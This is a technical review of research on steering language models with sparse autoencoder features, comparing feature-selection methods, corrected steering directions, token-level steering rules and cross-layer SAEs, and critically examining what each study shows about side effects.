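In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether features with clearer meanings steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity.

To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature from passages that activated it, then use the description to predict which of 14 new passages would activate it. The interpretability score is the share of correct predictions. They measured steering with *AxBench* and averaged both scores over 100 features from each SAE.

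The rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by steering performance had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, and disappeared among the densest.

These are averages over whole SAEs, so the result is more useful for choosing between SAEs than for choosing between features in the same SAE. Jedryszek and Crook later compared individual features in an experiment on the small model Pythia 70M. In an ordinary SAE, the correlation between interpretability and steering success was only 0.06.

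Wang and colleagues proposed choosing features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token:

ΔC = −log p(with steering) + log p(without steering)

Here p is the probability of whichever token is most likely. If steering raises it from 0.2 to 0.9, ΔC is about −1.5. They look for large changes in either direction. The table compares the average steering scores:

| Model | All features | Chosen by output score | Chosen by change in confidence |
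|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the scores in its table imply improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% on average. The 52.52% may be an average over individual SAEs. Both averages may be too high, because Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best. Some of these subsets contained only a few features, so luck could have played a large part in which one steered best.

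This method seems backwards as a way to avoid side effects, because it selects for features that disturb the model's predictions most, regardless of whether the newly favoured token is related to the target. The higher *AxBench* scores show that the chosen features can still be useful, but they don't show that steering with them leaves the model's other abilities intact.

Wang and colleagues also measured a correlation of −0.07 between interpretability and the percentage *gain* in steering from selection. They say the link between interpretability and steering vanishes after selection, but an SAE that steered badly to begin with has more room to gain, so this correlation doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant to how well the selected features steer.

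### Why the output score mattered little in another study

Jørgensen and Hansen's results seem to conflict with these. The output score was one step in how they chose features for Gemma 2 9B, and leaving it out made steering only slightly worse. Steering with their sparsest SAEs, which had about 10 active features per token, also worked no better than steering with denser ones.

The disagreement about the output score may be smaller than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen used a threshold of 0.001. In Arad and colleagues' test, that threshold raised the *AxBench* score by 27% at layer 20 but only 7% at layer 31. Most of the gain at layer 20 came from a threshold a hundred times higher.

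Better labels probably explain some of the difference too. Matching features to the tags on whole forum posts, as Jørgensen and Hansen did, would tend to exclude a feature that responds to a single word such as "primary". A feature that stays active throughout a discussion of baseball seems more likely to influence what the model writes next. If so, the output score mainly removes features with misleading labels, so it helps less when the labels are good.

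The layer may matter as well. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their method at layer 32 of 42, in the part of the model where Arad and colleagues found most of the output features. They also tuned each feature's strength more thoroughly, which could help with features that work only within a narrow range of strengths. No one has tested these explanations separately.

Wang and colleagues found that interpretability was a better predictor of steering in sparser SAEs, and Jørgensen and Hansen found that sparser SAEs didn't steer better. These results don't really conflict, because the first is about predicting steering performance and the second is about the performance itself.

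### Combining similar features

Because of feature splitting, a single feature may cover only part of a concept. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) try to recombine these parts in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. They start from four existing methods that rank features by how differently they activate on two sets of texts, such as toxic and polite sentences. Each method adds up the directions of the top k features, weighted by their average activations. Liu and colleagues tried values of k from 100 to 1,500, so the existing methods are already broad interventions.

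Their method, NIFS, changes which features fill the k places:

1. Make a pool of the 2k highest-ranked features.
2. Take the top feature as a core feature and add the few features in the pool whose directions are most similar to it.
3. Repeat with the next feature in the ranking until there are k features in total.
4. Multiply each added neighbour's weight by its cosine similarity to the closest core feature.

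NIFS therefore doesn't increase the number of features. It replaces some of them with lower-ranked ones that point in similar directions.

Liu and colleagues tested NIFS on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, steering the models to answer from a supplied text rather than memory, write positive reviews, and avoid toxic language. NIFS raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, method and goal, but only by 1.4 percentage points on average and 4.5 at most. On the two writing tasks, a fluency score based on short word sequences changed by at most 0.04, and unsteered text scored about 4.

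Neither measure shows whether the model got worse at anything else. Damage to the model can also raise the success rate. With one of the original methods, steering Llama 2 with more features produced unusually low toxicity because the model had stopped writing meaningful text. Liu and colleagues noticed this and used only 100 features in that case, but NIFS had its largest gain with this same combination of model, method and goal.

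In theory, combining similar features could make steering more or less specific. Suppose a core feature and its neighbour have unit-length directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding the core feature at 1 and the neighbour at 0.5, as NIFS would, moves the activation by about 1.32 in total and by 1.25 along the core direction. Adding two perpendicular features at 1 each moves it by 1.41 in total but only by 1 along the core direction. NIFS therefore pushes further towards the target with a shorter vector if the neighbour represents the same concept, but otherwise part of the push goes towards an unrelated concept.

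Some of the neighbours do seem unrelated. In the detoxification task on Gemma 2 2B, NIFS paired a feature for strong frustration or anger with one for profanity, which makes sense, but their cosine similarity was only 0.20. It paired a feature for differing values in relationships with one for programming errors at 0.44. The less sensible neighbour therefore got more than twice the similarity weighting. (The labels could be wrong, of course.)

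On the detoxification task, using ten times as many features lowered the success rate by 1.4 to 3.3 points, depending on the method. The baseline scores in this test don't match those in the main results, so the exact numbers may not be reliable. A matched comparison on math, knowledge and nearby behaviours would show whether NIFS makes steering less specific.

### Training an SAE with fewer features

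Another option is to change the SAE so that more of its features are worth choosing. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalized the squares of the SAE's weights to discourage large weights. They constrained every decoder direction to length one, so in practice the penalty affected only the encoder.

With the penalty, only 1,699 of the 16,384 features in the SAEs for Pythia 70M stayed usable, whereas all of them did without it. The surviving features were much more reproducible. The share that also appeared in SAEs trained from other random starting weights rose from under 2% to about 35%.

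Jedryszek and Crook then sampled 300 usable features from each SAE and had a language model explain them. They steered each explained feature on three prompts at a fixed strength of 5. A second language model, GPT-5.1, judged whether the steered text was more closely related to the feature's concept than the unsteered text.

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Features sampled | 300 | 300 |
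| Features with a valid explanation | 300 | 185 |
| Steered texts | 900 | 555 |
| Successes | 57 (6.3%) | 72 (13.0%) |

The success rate doubled, but only among features the language model could explain. The penalty left 115 of the 300 sampled features without a valid explanation. Counting those as failures would reduce the success rate to 72 in 900, or 8.0%, which is too close to 6.3% to rule out chance. That is the most pessimistic reading, since some unexplained features might steer well towards a concept nobody identified, although someone choosing a feature by its label couldn't use them.

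The penalty also raised the correlation between a feature's interpretability and its steering success, but only from 0.06 to 0.14, so a clear label was still a poor predictor of whether steering with the feature would work.

Jedryszek and Crook suggest that steering improved because the penalty removed redundant directions that would otherwise have interfered. They didn't measure this interference. At the sparsity level where they tested steering, the average overlap between pairs of usable decoder directions was almost the same with the penalty (0.042) as without it (0.043). Each feature's closest neighbours, which matter most for side effects, could still have changed without much effect on that average.

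Their judge also graded only the text's link to the concept, not its fluency or whether it followed the prompt, so a text that repeated one relevant word could count as a success. A smaller dictionary might also have broader features, which could make steering more effective but less precise. Jedryszek and Crook propose comparing their SAE with an ordinary one that has the same number of usable features. Adding tests of unrelated abilities to that comparison would show whether the penalty also reduces side effects.

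## Can a corrected direction or selective timing reduce the side effects?

Even with a well-chosen feature, steering usually pushes along the feature's decoder direction on every token. In tests, corrected directions have scored better than decoder directions on combined measures of effect and coherence, and steering only some tokens has preserved much of the model's fluency. But few of these tests cover the abilities that single-feature steering has damaged most, such as written math.

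### Correcting the direction

Steering with a feature sometimes produces something other than the concept the feature responds to. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active on the month in dates such as "1st of January". Steering along its decoder direction made the model write the digits of years, presumably because a year often comes next. Arad and colleagues later recommended discarding such features, but Chalnev and colleagues looked for a different direction that would produce the intended concept.

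Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering, starts by measuring what a push does to the text:

1. Steer the model with a vector and have it write many short texts.
2. Run the finished texts back through the model as ordinary input, and encode the activations with an SAE.
3. Average each feature's activation over all the tokens, and subtract its average in texts written without steering.

The result, y, lists the change in each of the SAE's 16,384 features. A feature changes in y only if the text does, so y is closer to what a user would notice than Duan's collateral score, which counts features disturbed inside the steered model.

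When the month feature's decoder direction was used for steering, a feature with no clear meaning, active on 45% of tokens, rose more than three times as much as any other. Even steering along a single decoder direction can therefore have a large effect that is hard to interpret.

Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of 50,000 vectors, which they took from the decoder of a larger SAE at the same layer. They then fitted a linear map that predicts the effects of any vector:

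ŷ = xM + b

Here x is the steering vector, scaled to length one, and ŷ is the predicted list of changes. M is a matrix with one column per feature, and b is the change that the map predicts whatever the vector. To target feature j, they calculate

s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

and scale s to length one. M_j is column j of the matrix, which is the direction that the map predicts will raise feature j the most. Mb is the direction that should add most to the common change b, so subtracting it pushes against that change.

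M_j doesn't account for the predicted effects on all the other features. Chalnev and colleagues tried a more obvious approach, using the pseudoinverse to solve the equation for a vector that raises feature j and changes the other features as little as possible. It scored lower than M_j on all nine topics they tested.

They think M_j works because of how they chose the strength of each push in the training data. They increased it until the model's prediction loss had risen by 0.5, so a vector that disturbed many features got a weaker push.

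Suppose two directions each raise a wedding feature by 0.1 per unit of push, but one has larger side effects. The cleaner direction might allow a push of 40 before the loss rises by 0.5, and the messier one a push of only 10. The data would then show the feature rising by 4 for the cleaner direction and by 1 for the messier one. Both vectors enter the fit with length one, so the map would treat the cleaner direction as four times as effective. This explanation is plausible, but the paper offers it as an intuition and doesn't test it separately.

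### Does the corrected direction do less damage?

Chalnev and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B and 9B towards nine topics. The models continued the words "I think" for 32 tokens, and GPT-4o mini graded the texts for the topic and for coherence. They rescaled both grades to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied them. The table shows the scores at each method's best strength:

| | Dense vector | Decoder direction | SAE-Targeted Steering |
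|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, average of nine topics | 0.217 | 0.129 | 0.360 |
| Gemma 2 2B, London | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.538 |
| Gemma 2 2B, weddings | 0.177 | 0.263 | 0.543 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Christianity | 0.349 | 0.090 | 0.330 |
| Gemma 2 9B, average of nine topics | 0.253 | 0.218 | 0.338 |

SAE-Targeted Steering had the highest score on seven topics in the smaller model but only four in the larger one. In the larger model, the dense vector beat it on four others and roughly tied with it on another.

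On London, neither the dense vector nor the decoder direction produced mentions of the city, even at high strengths. The corrected direction has a big lead there because it does produce them, so the lead doesn't show that it does less damage.

The coherence grades for SAE-Targeted Steering are also suspicious, because moderate steering raised them from 0.64, the score without steering, to about 0.71. Chalnev and colleagues suspect that subtracting Mb caused the increase. Steering with that term alone raised coherence to 0.72, while random vectors produced no such increase.

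At a strength of 100, almost every text steered with that term alone contained a proper noun. GPT-4o mini may have given higher grades to texts with names. The dense vector and the decoder direction didn't get the same subtraction, so some of the gap between the methods could come from a grading bias toward names.

In a variant called rotation steering, Chalnev and colleagues used M to find a single rotation, applied it to each decoder direction, and again subtracted Mb. The average score in Gemma 2 2B was 0.312, more than twice that of the plain decoder directions, and the variant beat SAE-Targeted Steering on four of the nine topics. If one rotation helps so many features, much of the error in their directions may be systematic. But some of this gain, too, could come from subtracting Mb.

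The corrected direction can still bring in related concepts. The best steering strength for London was 100, but above 160 the model wrote almost entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London.

These tests provide little evidence about damage to other abilities because the models had no instruction training, the texts were very short, and coherence was the only side effect graded.

### Steering only when a prompt looks harmful

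A model needs steering toward refusal only when a request is harmful. Phi-3 Mini lost much of its accuracy when O'Brien and colleagues steered it constantly with a refusal feature. To limit the damage, they had a separate classifier read each prompt first and steered only if it judged the prompt unsafe. Otherwise, the model ran normally, without the SAE.

Selective steering raised refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts by 27.57 percentage points, from about 58% to 86%. Constant steering raised them by 37.69 points, so selective steering kept roughly three quarters of the gain. It lost the rest because the classifier mistook some harmful prompts for safe ones. O'Brien and colleagues report that selective steering greatly reduced the losses on other tasks.

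That recovery is expected, because questions about history or grade-school math rarely look harmful, so the classifier should let nearly all of them through to the unsteered model. The steering itself is no more precise than before, and it still degrades the answer just as much when the classifier flags a harmless prompt by mistake.

The WildGuard dataset was also a favourable test, because the same people made both the dataset and the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, to judge whether the replies were refusals as well. They expect attacks that fool such classifiers to get past selective steering too.

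A developer who trusts a classifier to recognise harmful requests does not need steering to refuse them, because the system can return a fixed refusal. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering on borderline prompts, where the classifier is unsure. Steering would then have a use that a fixed refusal does not cover, but many borderline prompts are harmless questions that sound dangerous, and over-refusal is most likely on those.

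### Choosing which tokens to steer

When steering depends on a classification of the prompt, the whole reply is either steered or left alone. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, instead decide whether to steer at each token. They argue that many tokens already fit the desired behaviour, so steering them does damage with little benefit.

They first build a direction from several features. To reduce toxicity, for example, they run 200 toxic and 200 neutral texts through an SAE and find the ten features whose average activation is most elevated in the toxic ones. They add up the ten decoder directions and scale the sum to length one, which gives v. The edit is

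h' = h + mαv

where m is 1 on the tokens they steer and 0 on the others. The strength α is negative when the goal is to suppress a behaviour. Each method gets a budget, the share of tokens it may steer, and all methods use the same direction and strength.

Eshraghi and colleagues propose two rules for setting m. One, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), measures how far the activation already extends in the desired direction and steers if that is below a threshold, which they set so that steering uses the full budget. To reduce toxicity, the rule picks the tokens whose activations extend furthest along the toxic direction. This resembles Farrell and colleagues' unlearning method, which edits only tokens where a hazardous feature is active.

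Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS) also takes recent tokens into account. It expresses alignment in standard deviations from its usual level and subtracts this from a target level, which gives the current shortfall e. It also keeps a running average ē of the shortfall over roughly the last five tokens. The probability of steering the current token is

p = p₀ + κ_p e + κ_i ē

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off. Eshraghi and colleagues set κ_p to 1 and κ_i to 0.2, and adjust p₀ to fit the budget.

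Suppose p₀ is 0 and the current token falls short of the target by 0.4. The probability of steering is 0.48 if the running average is also 0.4, but 0.32 if the average is −0.4 because recent tokens were above the target. CLABS is therefore more likely to steer when recent tokens have also fallen short.

A rule like this could overshoot and oscillate, because steering changes the alignment that determines the next decision. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that it settles down in a simplified linear model, where a share φ of a token's alignment carries over to the next and steering adds a fixed amount g. One condition is 0 ≤ φ − gκ_p < 1, so the correction for the current shortfall can't exceed the carry-over, and another limits κ_i. The proof covers only the alignment score, so it doesn't guarantee that the text stays good.

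They tested the rules on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with the goals of reducing toxicity and of expressing fear or sadness. To measure damage, they gave the steered models 200 everyday instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following. The table shows the average perplexity of the answers (lower is better):

| Model and goal | No steering | Every token | Random half | Half chosen by CFP | Half chosen by CLABS |
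|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, less toxicity | 23.0 | 41.2 | 30.2 | 24.5 | 23.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fear | 23.0 | 48.6 | 33.1 | 27.1 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, less toxicity | 21.4 | 36.9 | 27.8 | 22.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sadness | 21.4 | 40.3 | 30.2 | 24.6 | 23.6 |

Repeated three-word sequences followed the same pattern. On Gemma with the toxicity direction, their share was 9% when every token was steered and 1% to 2% when either of the two rules limited steering to half the tokens.

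At the same budget, the rules also changed the target behaviour more than random selection did, with two to three times the effect at the smallest budgets. With about half the tokens steered, CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the full effect on fear and sadness. The choice of tokens matters, since a better choice gave both a larger effect and less damage.

Most of this benefit comes from using the current token. In a test on Gemma at a budget of one half, steering blindly reduced the toxicity score by 0.12, using only the current shortfall reduced it by 0.21, and adding the running average reduced it by 0.24. The last two results each varied by about 0.02 between runs, so CLABS's memory, the running average, adds little here.

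However, Eshraghi and colleagues did not compare steering half the tokens at full strength with steering all of them more weakly. They fixed the strength at the largest value that had kept the text fluent in preliminary runs. Louapre found that fluency can collapse within a narrow range of strengths, so a slightly weaker push on every token might also have preserved much of the fluency. The experiment shows that CFP and CLABS choose tokens well, but not that choosing tokens works better than lowering the strength.

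Two language models also compared the steered answers with unsteered ones. When half the tokens were steered against toxicity in Gemma, GPT-5 mini preferred CFP's answers to the unsteered ones 57% of the time. It preferred answers with every token steered 43% of the time. For fear, the figures were 47% and 38%.

Reducing toxicity seems unlikely to make a model better at everyday tasks, yet even steering a random fifth of the tokens produced answers that beat the unsteered ones slightly more than half the time. This may be because neither model had been trained to follow instructions, so the unsteered answers were weak. When asked how to become an author, for example, unsteered Gemma replied that it had been writing for a while but didn't know how to get published.

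The judges' preferences also provide little evidence about factual knowledge. Asked how US states got their names, Gemma steered with CFP generated the false claim that the 13 original colonies were named after the British monarchs who ruled them. Several, including Massachusetts and Connecticut, have Native American names. The unsteered model made almost the same mistake. Eshraghi and colleagues present the steered answer as an example of the model staying informative.

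### Training features to match the next layer

SAE-Targeted Steering and the token rules both start from ordinary SAEs, which are trained without regard to what later layers do with the activations. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) changes the training instead.

At each layer, an encoder turns the activation into a sparse list of features, and a decoder uses the list to predict the activation at the *next* layer. After a first round of training on that task, a second round starts at the last layer, where the features have to reproduce the model's output, and works backwards. At each earlier layer, the next layer's encoder turns the predicted activation into features, which are trained to match those of the real activation. This is meant to give each feature a clear successor in the next layer.

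This steering method averages each feature's activation over examples with the desired quality and over examples without it, then takes the difference. It adds a multiple of all these differences to the features at every layer. Gemma 2 2B has 36,864 features per layer, so this intervention can be extremely broad.

Kaneko and colleagues compared their method with seven others, including ordinary SAEs. They adjusted each method's strength until the KL divergence between the predictions with and without steering was 0.05 per token, then measured the change in the target behaviour. Matched comparisons usually do the reverse, holding the effect constant and comparing the damage. The reasoning is similar, since a method that changes the target behaviour more at the same KL divergence presumably changes other things less.

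Across eight models and two tasks, sparse-to-sparse features had the largest effect in 15 of 16 cases, and their lead over every alternative was statistically significant in 12. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with these features changed the probability that a continuation was positive by 0.213 on average, compared with 0.161 for an ordinary SAE and 0.193 for the best alternative, an SAE trained to preserve the model's output.

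The results for the other task, truthfulness, are harder to interpret. Kaneko and colleagues report an "improvement" of 0.550 on TruthfulQA for Gemma 2 2B. If this means 55 percentage points, it would be a surprisingly large gain for a small model whose predictions had barely changed. It may be a relative improvement, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

Equal KL divergence also doesn't mean equal side effects, as Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge. One intervention might change only the adjectives in film reviews, while another with the same divergence might change the answers to sums. The researchers tuned steering strengths on texts from the two tasks and didn't test whether steering harmed unrelated abilities.

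Kaneko and colleagues' comparison also leaves out damage that occurs before any steering. They replace the model's activations with the decoder's predictions at every layer, without adding back an error term. In GPT-2 Large, this alone raised perplexity by 6.8% and lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, by 2.2 points. It also caused a KL divergence of 0.083 on ordinary web text, more than the 0.05 they allowed for steering. They report these losses but measure the effects of steering against the already altered model, while a user would experience both.

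### Cost and granularity

These methods ask for very different things in return for their gains:

| Method | Data | Extra computation | What a person can interpret |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-Targeted Steering | Texts written under 50,000 different pushes, without labels | A large one-time cost for each model and layer | The target feature and the predicted effects, but not the vector itself |
| Steering after a classifier's verdict | Labelled prompts to train the classifier | A second model reads every prompt | The steered feature, but not necessarily the classifier's reasons |
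| CFP and CLABS | 200 texts on each side, plus 100 to set the budget | About a millionth of the cost of running the model | Ten features and an alignment score for each token |
| Sparse-to-sparse features | A billion tokens of text, plus labelled examples of the behaviour | 12.3 hours of training on one GPU for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 8.2 for an ordinary SAE | Individual features and their successors, but hardly a push along thousands of them |

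SAE-Targeted Steering may require a lot of computation up front. When Chalnev and colleagues measured individual features of their SAE, they generated 896 texts of 32 tokens for each feature. If they did the same for all 50,000 vectors, the model generated about 1.4 billion tokens. But once M exists, anyone can target any of the 16,384 features without further measurements.

Kaneko and colleagues have some evidence that their features are easier to follow from layer to layer. They took 50 features at one layer of GPT-2 Large and paired each with its strongest successor in the next layer. A language model judged that the two features had the same meaning in 72% of pairs, compared with 48% for the SAE trained to preserve the output. This helps someone who wants to understand a single feature, but not necessarily someone who wants to understand a steering vector that changes thousands of features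 at every layer.

Whether a mixed direction is still fine-grained depends on whether we count the SAE features it touches or the features that change in the text. The vector from SAE-Targeted Steering may well touch many SAE features, since it need not resemble any single decoder direction, but it is meant to change one feature in the finished text. The plain decoder direction for months changes one feature inside the model and several others in the text. For someone who cares about what the model writes, the number of features that change in the text seems more relevant. Chalnev and colleagues' grades for topic and coherence don't show whether their corrected vectors keep that number low.

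Mixing features that have the same effect on the text could even make steering more precise, but their decoder directions may not show which features those are. Chalnev and colleagues looked for features related to a wedding feature in an older Gemma model. They found features for parents and siblings when they searched by similar decoder directions, but features for the bride and groom, the ceremony and the venue when they searched by similar effects. They picked these features by hand, so this is only suggestive, but it is a reason to doubt methods such as Liu and colleagues', which combine features by the similarity of their directions.

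Eshraghi and colleagues chose their ten features by how much more active the features were in texts with the target behaviour. This method could select features that only detect toxic language and have other effects when pushed, as the month feature does. They used ten features throughout, so their results don't show whether one good feature, steered on the same tokens, would have worked as well.
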